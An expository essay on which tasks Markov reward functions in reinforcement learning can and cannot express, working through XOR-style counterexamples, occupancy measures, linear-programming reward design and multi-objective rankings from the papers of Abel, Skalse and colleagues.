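# What Markov rewards cannot express, and what reward machines add

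## Rewards, policies and what it means to express a task

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. After each action the agent receives a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour so that it collects more reward over time. The designer has to express almost everything they want from the agent through this reward.

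The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 2004 that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single received number, the reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) set out to make this reward hypothesis precise in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. In most of the field, the reward depends only on the latest step. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some quite simple tasks have no reward of that kind. A reward machine, a small automaton that keeps track of part of the past, can express some of these tasks.

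### States, policies and returns

An environment consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a starting state, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and the agent's action. A step from state s through action a to next state s′ is called a transition, written (s, a, s′).

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In general, the choice can depend on the whole history of states and actions. Under a stationary policy, it depends only on the current state. A deterministic stationary policy assigns one action to each state, so an environment with two states and two actions has four such policies.

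The objective comes from a reward function R, which attaches a number to each transition, and a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, keep the objective apart from the environment, which lets them compare different kinds of objective on the same ground. Environment and objective together make up a Markov decision process. A complete run of states and actions is a trajectory, and its return is the discounted sum of its rewards:

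G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

Because chance plays a part, one policy can produce many trajectories. The value of a policy π, or J(π), is its expected return.

A robot starts in a hall and at each step can either stay where it is or try to cross between the hall and a lab. The door sticks, so crossing from the hall works only half the time, though crossing back always works. The reward is 1 for each step the robot stays in the lab and 0 otherwise, and γ is ½. One policy is to cross when in the hall and stay when in the lab. If the door opens at the first attempt, the rewards are 0, 1, 1, 1, … and the return is ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. If it opens at the second attempt, the return is ½; at the third, it is ¼, and so on. These cases have probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛, …, so the value of the policy is ½ + ⅛ + 1/32 + … = ⅔.

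### "Markov" is relative to the state

The reward in this example is a Markov reward, which means it depends only on the latest transition. Some authors let it depend only on the state and the action. Within one fixed environment, this does not change a policy's value, because one can average the reward over the possible next states beforehand.

A history-dependent reward can take the entire past as its input. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) covers both Markov and history-dependent rewards with one definition, a function that takes any finite run of states and actions, together with the state it leads to, and returns a number. In its example, an agent in an office has to complete sub-tasks in a set order and receives rewards of 1, 2 and 10 along the way. Arriving at the place of the second sub-task should earn 2 only if the agent has already finished the first,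 but the arrival itself looks the same either way.

The two-room robot is a simpler example. Suppose it should receive a reward of 1 the first time it enters the lab and nothing for later entries. Every entry is the same transition, (hall, cross, lab), so a Markov reward must give the same value each time. This changes if the state includes one more bit that records whether the robot has been in the lab before. The robot can then be in the hall without having visited the lab, in the hall after a visit, or in the lab. The first entry is now a different transition from later ones, so a Markov reward can express the designer's original task.

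Whether a reward is Markov depends on the list of states, which somebody has to choose. In a grid world, a standard toy environment made of square cells, the states are usually the agent's coordinates, which leave out the direction it came from. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes reward machines as a way to keep just enough memory to make a history-dependent reward Markov again.

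Putting the whole history into the state makes every reward Markov. But no state would then occur twice in a run, and Abel and colleagues doubt that such rewards are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length. The question of what reward can express would also become nearly trivial. Bowling and colleagues start from preferences over histories that satisfy the four classical rationality axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. A utility function over histories then represents those preferences, and one can reward the agent after each step with the resulting change in utility. These rewards add up to the utility of the finished history, minus a constant, so the reward hypothesis follows almost immediately. However, computing the reward generally requires a complete memory of everything so far, which a bounded agent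 or observer may not have.

The impossibility results therefore apply to a fixed set of states and concern what a Markov reward on those states can express. Because of this restriction, a critic can always reply that the designer picked the wrong states, and sometimes the critic is right. It then matters how much memory the better states need. Reward machines are one way to add that memory.

### Value as a dot product

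Adding up returns trajectory by trajectory is clumsy. It is easier to count transitions. The occupancy measure of a policy, m(π), lists for every transition the expected number of times the policy makes it, where an occurrence at time t counts as γᵗ:

m(π)[s, a, s′] = Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a, sₜ₊₁ = s′)

For the robot that crosses in the hall and stays in the lab, the list looks like this.

| Transition | Occupancy | Reward | Product |
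|---|---|---|---|
| hall, stay, hall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| hall, cross, hall (door sticks) | ⅔ | 0 | 0 |
| hall, cross, lab | ⅔ | 0 | 0 |
| lab, stay, lab | ⅔ | 1 | ⅔ |
| lab, cross, hall | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The products sum to ⅔, the value found earlier. This holds in general, because the expected return is a sum over time steps and one can regroup that sum by transition. Treat the reward function as a vector with one entry per transition, and the value of a policy is a dot product:

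J(π) = R · m(π)

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, describe this as a two-step calculation. The first step turns a policy into a point in space, and the second applies a linear function to that point. The reward enters only in the second step. If each attempt at the door now carries a penalty of ¼, we can update the value without simulating the robot again. The two crossing rows contribute −¼ × (⅔ + ⅔) = −⅓, so the value drops to ⅓.

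Value is linear in the occupancy measure, but not in the action probabilities. Under the original reward, the policy "cross in the hall, stay in the lab" is worth ⅔ and "always stay" is worth 0. If a robot tosses a fair coin once at the start to choose between these policies and then keeps to its choice, its occupancy measure is exactly halfway between theirs and its value is ⅓. If it instead tosses the coin at every step in the hall, it gets a new chance to leave each time, so its occupancy measure is different and its value is 0.4.

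If a policy's occupancy measure is the average of those of two other policies, its value is the average of their values under every Markov reward. Most of the later proofs use this consequence. No Markov reward can rank the policy above both of the others or below both, so none can express a task that requires such a ranking. One can prove this without searching through reward functions.

### Alice, Bob and the task

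Abel and colleagues approach the question of what a task is through a thought experiment. Alice is a designer who has a task in mind, and Bob is a learning agent who maximises whatever reward he receives. Alice first has to work out what she wants from Bob, then find a signal that will get him to do it. In the first stage, she might think in ordinary language. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021), in a DeepMind blog post that shares the paper's title, give the examples of balancing a pole and reaching any winning position on a chessboard. Reward belongs to the second stage, as one possible way to convey the task.

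With the stages apart, expressivity becomes a mathematical question, which is whether every task of a given form has some Markov reward that conveys it. More recently, Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, put the same point in linguistic terms. They treat the reward as syntax and the preference over policies that it induces as its meaning. On this account, a reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and doubling every reward in the two-room building leaves the meaning of the reward function unchanged because the policies keep their order.

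The form matters because familiar ways of stating a task leave a lot out. Abel and colleagues use a textbook grid world with a goal cell and a fire cell. "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" identifies the best behaviour but doesn't specify whether walking straight into the fire is worse than standing still for ever, which Alice surely cares about.

### Three demands a reward might have to meet

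The weakest requirement is that one chosen policy be optimal. This is easy to satisfy for a deterministic stationary policy by setting the reward to 1 when the agent takes the action the policy assigns to the current state, and −1 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy then receives 1 at every step, for a total of 1/(1 − γ), which is the maximum possible. Each departure at time t lowers the total by 2γᵗ, so any other optimal policy differs only in states the agent never reaches. Skalse and Abate use rewards of 0 and −1 instead, and the same argument applies.

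No Markov reward can make a policy that has to randomise the only optimal one. Skalse and Abate give the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. The expected reward of this mixture is the average of the expected rewards of the three moves, so the mixture can be optimal only if all three are equal, in which case playing rock every time is also optimal.

To write down this trivial reward, Alice must already know the right action in every state, which leaves Bob little to learn. Bowling and colleagues object similarly to defining goals through behaviour at all, because intelligence would then mean only executing a policy that somebody had already specified.

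Alice can make a stronger demand by listing the acceptable policies. The reward must then make all of them optimal and every other policy strictly worse. For instance, she might be happy for Bob to go round a building in either direction, provided he does not turn back halfway. Abel and colleagues also consider a looser version, in which acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one.

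An even stronger requirement is that the reward reproduce a whole ranking. In a policy ordering, Alice ranks policies, and their expected returns must give the same ranking. In a trajectory ordering, she ranks individual runs, and their returns must do the same. A trajectory ordering lets her say that reaching the goal safely within thirty steps is good and that reaching some halfway point within twenty is also acceptable. Abel and colleagues rank only deterministic policies and let Alice leave some pairs uncompared. Skalse and Abate, like Subramani and colleagues, include policies that randomise and require a complete ranking.

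Skalse and Abate give a practical reason for requiring this much of the reward, even if Alice only wants good behaviour. In a complex problem such as robotics, training rarely finds the optimal policy. Bob usually ends up with a suboptimal one, so the reward has to correctly rank the policies he might plausibly find.

The 1 and −1 reward makes the policy Alice asked for optimal, but it can rank a policy that steps into a fire far above one that takes a safe detour. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the chosen policy follows a route past a fire. Its value is 10. A second policy copies it until time 3, when it steps into the fire and stays there, taking the prescribed action from then on. Its value is 10 − 2 × 0.729, or about 8.54. A third policy takes a safe detour that departs from the prescribed actions on the first five steps and then rejoins the route. Its value is about 1.81.

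Still, a complete ranking is a strict requirement. A reward fails it by putting two very bad policies in the wrong order, even if no training run would ever produce either one, and Alice might not care about that mistake. A designer therefore learns more from a proof that no Markov reward can pick out a particular set of good policies than from a proof that none can reproduce a particular complete ranking, because picking out a set is a weaker requirement.

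### One environment or many

It also matters whether Alice knows which environment Bob will act in. When Subramani and colleagues say that one way of specifying objectives can express another, they mean that in every environment it can produce all of the other's policy orderings. This definition lets Alice write a different reward for each environment. A stricter standard requires one reward that works in all of them. Abel and colleagues prove that for some tasks, and some collections of environments with the same states and actions, each environment has a suitable reward but no single reward suits them all.

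Skalse and Abate argue that the stricter standard is often the relevant one, since much of the point of reinforcement learning is to specify tasks for environments that nobody has mapped. Their example is the instruction that the agent should always be able to return to where it started. Suppose two buildings each have a room with something useful in it, and they differ only in that the room's door locks behind the robot in one of them. Alice wants the robot to go in and stay there if it could still get out, and to keep away otherwise. A robot that goes in and stays makes the same transitions in both buildings, and so does a robot that keeps away. Under any single reward function, each policy therefore has the same return in both buildings, so the two policies are ranked the same way in both, although Alice wants opposite rankings.

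## Sets and orderings of policies that no Markov reward can express

Abel and colleagues prove their main theorem for three kinds of task: sets of acceptable policies, policy orderings and trajectory orderings. They compare deterministic stationary policies by their value from a fixed starting state, and trajectories by their return over a fixed number of steps.

For each of these kinds of task, they prove that some environment contains one that no Markov reward can express. Other environments contain no such task. If only one action is available, there is only one policy, and any reward makes it optimal. If there are several actions but only one state, each policy repeats one action forever, so Alice can express any ranking of the policies by giving better actions higher rewards.

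### A different action in each state

The example behind the theorem has two states, s₀ and s₁, and two actions, a₁ and a₂. The policy π₁₂ takes a₁ in s₀ and a₂ in s₁, and the other three policies follow the same naming pattern. Alice wants Bob to take each action in exactly one state, so she accepts π₁₂ and π₂₁ and rejects π₁₁ and π₂₂. The task resembles XOR, the logical operation that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

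Bob starts in s₀ and changes state at every step, whichever action he takes. In the trajectory version of the proof, both actions lead from s₀ to s₁. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) works through the same example with numbers that fit this reading.

Bob is therefore in s₀ at times 0, 2, 4 and so on, and in s₁ at times 1, 3, 5 and so on. His discounted visits to s₀ add up to 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²), and his visits to s₁ add up to γ/(1 − γ²). With γ = 0.9 these weights are 5.26 and 4.74, and they are the same for all four policies, since Bob's actions have no influence on where he goes. The values are:

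V₁₂ = 5.26 R(s₀, a₁) + 4.74 R(s₁, a₂)

V₂₁ = 5.26 R(s₀, a₂) + 4.74 R(s₁, a₁)

V₁₁ = 5.26 R(s₀, a₁) + 4.74 R(s₁, a₁)

V₂₂ = 5.26 R(s₀, a₂) + 4.74 R(s₁, a₂)

The first two lines contain the same four terms as the last two, so V₁₂ + V₂₁ = V₁₁ + V₂₂ under every reward. Suppose Alice finds a reward that makes π₁₂ and π₂₁ both optimal, with value v. Then V₁₁ and V₂₂ add up to 2v. Neither can exceed v, the maximum, so both equal v, and the two policies that Alice rejects are also optimal.

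A few attempts show how this plays out.

| Reward (0 where not listed) | V₁₂ | V₂₁ | V₁₁ | V₂₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a₁ in s₀, 1 for a₂ in s₁ | 10 | 0 | 5.26 | 4.74 |
| 0.9 for a₁ in s₀, 1 for a₁ in s₁ | 4.74 | 4.74 | 9.47 | 0 |
| 1 for both actions in both states | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The first reward makes one acceptable policy the best of the four and the other the worst. The second gives the acceptable policies equal values, but "always a₁" has twice the value of either. Only a reward that makes Bob indifferent between all four policies gives both acceptable policies the maximum value.

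The reason is that a Bob who tosses a fair coin once to choose between the two acceptable policies makes each transition exactly as often, on average, as a Bob who tosses one to choose between the two rejected policies. The two mixtures therefore have the same occupancy measure. Miura turns this into a general test. A single Markov reward can put all the good policies above some threshold and all the bad ones below it exactly when no mixture of the good policies' occupancy measures equals a mixture of the bad ones'.

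Miura also shows that a second reward, with its own threshold, would be enough. Together, the two thresholds require Bob's discounted count of a₂ to be between 2 and 8. The acceptable policies have counts of 4.74 and 5.26, and the rejected ones have counts of 0 and 10.

The same example shows that Markov rewards cannot express some tasks of the other two kinds either. A set of acceptable policies is a policy ordering with two levels, so the ordering that ties π₁₂ with π₂₁ and puts both above the rest is also inexpressible. For trajectories, suppose Alice compares two-step runs and prefers the two in which Bob switches actions to the two in which he repeats himself. The return of a run is R(s₀, ·) + γR(s₁, ·). The returns of the two good runs have the same sum as those of the two bad runs, so the good runs cannot both have higher returns than both bad runs.

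Abel and colleagues offer the rule of thumb that a reward is unlikely to put two policies at opposite ends of a ranking if they behave almost identically. In the two-state example, the rule holds exactly. There are 24 ways to rank the four policies without ties, and a Markov reward can produce 8 of them. In all 8, the best and worst policies differ in both states. No Markov reward can rank π₁₁ first and π₁₂ last, because these policies differ only in s₁. If a₂ is the worse action in s₁, then π₂₂ is worse than π₂₁ by the same amount as π₁₂ is worse than π₁₁, so either π₂₁ ranks above π₁₁ or π₂₂ ranks below π₁₂.

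### A reward chooses state by state

If a₁ is optimal in s₀, it stays optimal whichever optimal action Bob takes in s₁. Abel and colleagues explain the failure by saying that a Markov reward cannot make the right action in one state depend on which of several optimal actions Bob takes in another. Bowling and colleagues call this the entailment type of counterexample.

Skalse and Abate prove a general rule for which sets of policies a Markov reward can make optimal. Leaving aside states that Bob never reaches, the reward determines a list of allowed actions for each state, and the optimal policies are exactly those that always choose from these lists. Any combination of non-empty lists is possible, since Alice can give a reward of 0 for an allowed action and −1 for any other. No Markov reward can make a set of policies without this form the optimal set.

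The two-state environment has four policies and therefore 15 non-empty sets of policies. Each state has three possible lists of actions (a₁ only, a₂ only, or both), so 3 × 3 = 9 of these sets are expressible. The other six are the XOR set, its mirror image {π₁₁, π₂₂}, and the four sets that contain three policies.

The rule also applies to realistic tasks. In their DeepMind post, Abel and colleagues use a robot that must circle a block in the middle of a grid, either clockwise or counterclockwise. The states are the robot's coordinates. Both acceptable policies pass through every cell around the block, so if both are optimal, both directions are optimal in each of those cells. The smallest such grid is three cells by three, with eight cells around the block, so a reward that makes Alice's two policies optimal makes at least 2⁸ = 256 policies optimal. One of them goes clockwise in every cell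 except one, where it turns back, so the robot ends up moving between two neighbouring cells forever. To distinguish this from a full lap, the reward would need to depend on which way the robot was already going, which the coordinates don't include.

Memory would help both here and in the two-state example. Bowling and colleagues note that *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) already fixes the two-state example by adding extra state.

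### States the agent never reaches

Abel and colleagues give a second example with two states and two actions. This time, if Bob takes a₂ in s₀, he never reaches s₁. Alice accepts only π₂₁, but π₂₂ also takes a₂ in s₀, so the two policies differ only in s₁, which Bob never reaches under either. They have the same occupancy measure and therefore the same value under every reward, so Alice cannot make π₂₁ better than π₂₂.

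Alice's task is a much weaker objection to Markov rewards, and the literature mostly treats it that way, because the task distinguishes between two policies that never lead to different behaviour. Abel and colleagues call XOR the more interesting case, and they point out that the computer scientist Silviu Pitis had already proposed an axiom for rational preferences that rules out such distinctions. Miura excludes such tasks by requiring that no acceptable policy have the same occupancy measure as an unacceptable one. Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to a preference about outcomes that cannot occur.

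Alice might still have a reason to care about s₁, for instance if somebody could pick Bob up and put him there, but then the environment should include that possibility. If some of Bob's runs start in s₁, a reward of 1 for the prescribed action and −1 for any other makes π₂₁ the only optimal policy. Random starts need no new theory, because one can add an initial state from which every action leads to the desired distribution over starting states.

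Abel and colleagues give a grid-world example that shows both kinds of failure. The states are again the coordinates, and the task is to "always move the same direction". Alice accepts only four policies (always left, always right, always up and always down).

If Bob always starts in the same cell and his moves always succeed, no Markov reward can express the task, because of the cells he never reaches. A policy that goes left along his starting row and up everywhere else produces the same run as "always left", yet it is not on Alice's list. The task is also inexpressible if Bob can start in any cell. All four policies must then be optimal from every cell, so every direction is an optimal first move in every cell. By the rule of Skalse and Abate, every policy is then optimal, including ones that zigzag across the grid or walk in circles.

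### Optimal, or only better than the rest

So far every acceptable policy has had to be exactly optimal, a requirement Abel and colleagues call equal realisation. They also define a looser version, range realisation, in which the acceptable policies only have to do better than the unacceptable ones.

Range realisation can express some sets of policies that equal realisation cannot. If Alice accepts every policy in the alternating environment except "always a₂", equal realisation fails because a₁ and a₂ would both have to be optimal in s₀ and in s₁, which would make π₂₂ optimal too. Under range realisation, Alice can give a reward of 1 for a₁ and 0 for a₂ in both states. With γ = 0.9, the values are then 10 for π₁₁, 5.26 for π₁₂, 4.74 for π₂₁ and 0 for π₂₂, so every acceptable policy has a higher value than the unacceptable one. All four sets of three policies can be expressed this way, which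 raises the number of expressible sets from 9 to 13 out of 15. The XOR set and its mirror image remain inexpressible because the two policies in each set have the same total value as the two outside it, so they cannot both have higher values than the other two.

Alice had no preference among the three acceptable policies, but range realisation gives Bob a strong preference for π₁₁, and if he learns well he will always end up with it. Whether this is a problem depends on what Alice wanted the set for.

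If Alice only wants Bob to finish with some acceptable policy, she does not need either standard. She can choose one policy from her list and make it the only optimal one, as the first reward in the earlier table does for π₁₂. Similarly, a robot rewarded for clockwise moves will go round the block. So Alice can still get Bob to do something acceptable in the XOR task, but she cannot leave the choice between the two acceptable policies to him. The first reward also ranks the policies below the top poorly, since π₂₁, the second acceptable policy, is worth less than either of the rejected ones.

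### Letting Alice choose the discount and the transitions

Abel and colleagues prove that Alice still cannot express XOR if she can choose either the discount factor or the transitions as well as the reward.

The earlier calculation also proves the result for other discount factors. A different γ changes the weights 5.26 and 4.74, but the weights are still the same for every policy, so V₁₂ + V₂₁ still equals V₁₁ + V₂₂.

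Other transitions need a slightly longer argument, since Bob's actions may affect where he goes. If Bob never leaves s₀ when he always takes a₁ there, then π₁₂ and π₁₁ lead to identical behaviour and have the same value, so if one is optimal, so is the other. The same is true of π₂₁ and π₂₂ if he never leaves s₀ when he always takes a₂ there. In every remaining case, both acceptable policies reach s₁ at least some of the time. For π₁₂ to be optimal, a₁ must be optimal in s₀ and a₂ in s₁. For π₂₁ to be optimal, a₂ must be optimal in s₀ and a₁ in s₁. If both policies are optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, and so all four policies are optimal.

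Abel, Dabney and colleagues show in their appendix that the task also stays inexpressible if Alice requires the acceptable policies to have higher value from every state instead of only from the starting state.

### Finding a reward, or finding that there is none

For each kind of task, Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that determines whether any reward expresses the task in the given environment, and returns one if it exists.

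The algorithms use linear programming, a standard method for maximising a linear quantity subject to linear equations and inequalities. This works because a policy's value is the dot product of its occupancy measure and the reward. Alice can compute the occupancy measures from the environment without knowing the rewards, so the rewards are the only unknowns and every comparison between policies is a linear constraint on them.

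For a policy ordering, each of Alice's comparisons gives one constraint. A trajectory ordering is even simpler, because the return of a run is a discounted sum of the rewards along it. A reward of 0 everywhere satisfies any constraint of the form "at least as good as", so when Alice wants one policy to be strictly better, the program requires it to be better by a margin ε and makes ε as large as possible. The rewards also need bounds, for example between −1 and 1, because otherwise doubling the rewards would double the margin, and ε could grow without limit.

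A set of acceptable policies would seem to require a comparison with every policy outside the set. The algorithm avoids this by looking only at the fringe, which consists of the unacceptable policies that differ from some acceptable one in exactly one state. It works as follows for the XOR task. The acceptable policies are π₁₂ and π₂₁. Changing one action in either of them gives π₁₁ or π₂₂, so these two form the fringe. The program then looks for the rewards R that give the largest ε subject to

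m(π₁₂) · R = m(π₂₁) · R

m(π₁₁) · R + ε ≤ m(π₁₂) · R

m(π₂₂) · R + ε ≤ m(π₁₂) · R

The equation makes the acceptable policies equally good, and the inequalities make them better than the fringe policies. Adding the two inequalities gives V₁₁ + V₂₂ + 2ε ≤ 2V₁₂. Because of the equation, the right-hand side is V₁₂ + V₂₁, which always equals V₁₁ + V₂₂. So ε cannot be greater than 0, and the algorithm reports that no reward exists.

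If Alice instead accepts π₁₁ and π₁₂, the fringe is π₂₁ and π₂₂. The best reward function gives 1 for a₁ and −1 for a₂ in s₀, and gives both actions the same reward in s₁. The margin is 2 × 5.26, or about 10.5.

A reward that gives every acceptable policy a higher value than the policies on the fringe also gives it a higher value than those beyond the fringe. This follows from a standard result about policy improvement: starting from any policy, one can reach an optimal policy by changing one action at a time, without the value ever going down. Under such a reward, a path of this kind that starts from an acceptable policy can't leave the acceptable set, because it would have to move onto the fringe, where the value is lower, so the optimal policy at its end is acceptable. A path that starts from an unacceptable policy beyond the fringe also leads to an optimal policy, so it must enter the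 set at some point, and just before that it is on the fringe. The starting policy's value is therefore no higher than that of a fringe policy, which is lower than that of any acceptable policy.

The same argument gives another way to recognise inexpressible tasks. In an expressible set, any policy can be turned into any other by changing one action at a time without leaving the set. Turning π₁₂ into π₂₁ takes two changes, and Alice rejects the policy in between, whichever change comes first.

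In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues suggest treating the algorithm's failure to find a reward as a sign that the chosen states may leave out something the task depends on, as the coordinates do for the robot that has to complete a lap.

### What "efficient" means here

The algorithms run in polynomial time, meaning the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. But the input includes Alice's description of the task, which can be enormous.

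An environment with four states and three actions has 3⁴ = 81 deterministic policies. A grid of five cells by five with four actions has 4²⁵, or about 10¹⁵. If Alice wants Bob always to move in the same direction on this grid, her list has four entries. Each has 25 × 3 = 75 neighbours, so the fringe contains at most 300 policies and the linear program is small. (The bound in the proof, the number of actions times the number of acceptable policies, leaves out the number of states. The corrected bound is larger but still polynomial.)

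Suppose instead that Alice accepts every policy that keeps Bob out of the centre cell. There are more than 10¹⁴ of these, too many to list, although a penalty for entering the centre expresses the task perfectly. The algorithm is efficient for a designer who already has a short list of policies or comparisons. It helps little with a task that is easy to describe but corresponds to a vast number of policies.

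The result also requires that rewards can be any real numbers. A designer might prefer something simpler, such as a reward that is always 0 or 1. Abel and colleagues prove that deciding whether such a reward can reproduce a given list of policy comparisons is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. Their proof translates a hard logic puzzle into a problem of reward design. The puzzle is to make every clause in a set true, where each clause combines three true-or-false variables.

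In the translation, Bob makes a single decision, and each action sends him at random to one of several final states. The value of an action is the average of the rewards in those states. Each variable has one final state for "true" and one for "false", and an action that leads to either with equal probability. Alice ranks this action strictly between one that always earns 0 and one that always earns 1, which forces exactly one of the two states to have reward 1. For each clause, she ranks an action that leads to three final states above the action that always earns 0, which requires at least one of the three to have reward 1. A reward that satisfies all of Alice's comparisons is therefore a solution to the puzzle.

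### One reward for several environments

If Alice doesn't know which of several environments Bob will be in, she can put the constraints from all of them into one linear program. The program finds a reward that works in every environment, if one exists. There may be none, even if each environment has a suitable reward of its own. The proof of this is short and depends on a restriction.

Abel and colleagues use two environments with the same three states. From the start, Bob goes to s₁ or s₂ with equal probability, whatever he does. In the first environment, a₁ then keeps him where he is and a₂ moves him between s₁ and s₂. In the second, the actions have the opposite effects. Alice wants a₁ in s₁ and a₂ in s₂. In the first environment, Bob then ends up in s₁ and stays there, so she can give 1 for being in s₁ and −1 for s₂. In the second, he ends up in s₂, so she needs the opposite reward.

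This argument requires the reward to depend only on the state. If it can also depend on the action, Alice can give 1 for a₁ in s₁ and for a₂ in s₂, which works in both environments. Abel and colleagues state this assumption and suspect that similar examples exist for richer rewards. Skalse and Abate's example of the locking door does not need the assumption, but there Alice wants opposite rankings in the two buildings. When she wants the same set of policies everywhere, and every state comes up in every environment, rewarding the allowed actions in each state works in all of the environments or in none.

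### Learning from a computed reward

Abel and colleagues tested whether Bob can learn from a reward that the algorithm produces. They returned to the textbook grid world with a goal cell and a fire cell, which has four columns, three rows and one cell blocked by a wall. At each step, Bob has a 0.35 probability of slipping and moving at right angles to the direction he chose.

Alice's set contained two very cautious policies. Next to the fire, they steer Bob at right angles to the way he needs to go and rely on a slip to carry him onwards. The algorithm turned this set into a reward, and Bob learned from that reward with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run return of each action in each state. For comparison, he also learned from the usual reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering the fire. The researchers averaged the results over 50 runs, each with 250 episodes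 of ten steps.

With the computed reward, Bob quickly learned one of Alice's two policies. With the usual reward, his policy came close to hers but stayed slightly different. As Abel and colleagues point out, the two rewards stand for different objectives. The experiment measured how well Bob matched the set of policies behind the computed reward, so the result doesn't mean the usual reward is worse. The fast learning is also unsurprising, since Alice had to supply two complete policies before the reward could be computed, and the reward passed on much of that knowledge. The experiment does confirm that an ordinary learning algorithm can learn from a reward produced by the linear program, at least in a small grid.

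### How often random tasks fail

To find out how rare cases like XOR are, Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments and used the algorithm to check how many of them a Markov reward can express. They drew 200 random sets for each data point. The environment had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and random transitions, and each set contained two policies, except when they were varying one of these settings.

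In nearly all settings, some of the random sets were inexpressible. Range realisation succeeded clearly more often than equal realisation. The expressible share fell as the sets became larger and as the policies within a set became less alike. Abel and colleagues considered the second trend the most striking. They also varied the numbers of states and actions, the discount factor and the randomness of the transitions, but warned that the trends probably depend on the environments they used.

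For equal realisation, both of the main trends are explained by the rule that a reward determines the optimal actions separately in each state. Assume that every policy visits every state. Two policies then form an expressible set only if they differ in exactly one state. If they differ in two or more, combining their actions gives further policies that are also optimal, as in the XOR example. In an environment with four states and three actions, each policy differs in exactly one state from 8 of the other 80, so a randomly chosen pair is expressible one time in ten. For sets of three policies, 108 out of 85,320 are expressible, or about one in 800. No set of five is expressible, because the number of optimal policies is the product of the numbers of optimal actions in each state, which cannot be 5 when each state has at most three actions.

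Random pairs of policies are less likely to differ in exactly one state when the environment is larger. With six states instead of four, only about 1.6% do. This evidence suggests that a Markov reward can express almost none of the possible sets of policies.

Abel and colleagues conclude that inexpressible tasks are not just artificial corner cases. This is clearly right for sets of policies drawn at random, but the share of random sets that no Markov reward can express is a poor guide to how often a designer will run into the problem. Most random sets consist of unrelated policies that no designer would want to group together, while many ordinary instructions, such as "stay out of the centre cell", allow or forbid actions and transitions one at a time and therefore suit a Markov reward. A better guide is whether the right action in one place depends on what the agent did in another, as it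 does for the robot that may go round the block in either direction but must not turn back.

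## Trade-offs, constraints, risk and abilities

Designers tend to say that a robot should be quick but safe, should not gamble, or should never get stuck, and they rarely list the acceptable policies. Skalse and Abate ask when a single Markov reward can reproduce the complete ranking of policies, including randomised ones, that such an instruction implies.

### Several objectives

Suppose Alice has several reward functions, R₁ to Rₖ, perhaps one for speed and one for safety. Each reward function Rᵢ gives a policy π a value Jᵢ(π). Alice needs a rule that turns these values into one ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate use four such rules as their main examples.

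| Objective | Policy π ranks above policy π′ if |
|---|---|
| Lexicographic | π has the higher value on the first reward where their values differ |
| Max-min | the lowest of π's values is higher than the lowest of π′'s values |
| Threshold-counting | π reaches more of the thresholds c₁ to cₖ |
| Constrained | π′ misses the threshold c on J₁ and π has a higher J₁, or both reach it and π has a higher J₂ |

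A small example rules out most of these. Bob chooses once between two actions, a and b. Action a gives a reward of 1 under R₁ and 0 under R₂, written (1, 0), and action b gives (0, 1). If Bob takes a with probability p, his values are J₁ = p and J₂ = 1 − p.

Under max-min, "always a" and "always b" both score 0, and tossing a fair coin to choose between a and b scores ½, the highest possible. A single reward R gives the two pure policies the values R(a) and R(b), and the coin toss their average. An average can't be higher than both values, so no single reward ranks the coin toss above both pure policies. The coin toss can be optimal only if R(a) = R(b), and then every other policy is optimal too.

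A single reward can't express threshold-counting for a similar reason. If both thresholds are 0.4, a policy reaches both when p is between 0.4 and 0.6, and only one otherwise. The policies in that range must tie, which again requires R(a) = R(b), but then the policies outside the range tie with them too. For the constrained objective, if the threshold on J₁ is ½, the best policy is p = ½, and a single reward can't make it the only optimal one.

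Skalse and Abate prove in their Theorem 1 that if any single reward reproduces Alice's ranking, then so does a weighted sum w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ with fixed weights. In the example, a weighted sum gives Bob the value w₁p + w₂(1 − p), which rises steadily with p, falls steadily or stays flat, so it can't peak in the middle.

The proof relies on each value being a dot product, Jᵢ(π) = Rᵢ · m(π). If a single reward R reproduces Alice's ranking, it must give equal values to any two policies that have the same values on all k objectives, because Alice ranks them as tied. So if we start with a policy that gives every action some probability, and shift its occupancy measure slightly in a direction that leaves J₁ to Jₖ unchanged, the value under R can't change either. By a standard fact of linear algebra, a linear function that is constant in every direction where J₁ to Jₖ are all constant is a weighted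 sum of them. R therefore ranks policies exactly as some weighted sum of the objectives does.

The theorem assumes that Alice's ranking depends only on the k values, so she has no preference between two policies that do equally well on every objective. It also allows exceptions, where an apparently non-linear rule reduces to a weighted sum. Max-min does this if one objective is always the lowest, because the others then never affect the ranking. Max-min also has a second exception, although Skalse and Abate treat the first as the only one. If a gives rewards (1, 1.5) and b gives (0, −0.5), which objective is lower depends on p, but both values rise with p, so R₁ alone gives the max-min ranking.

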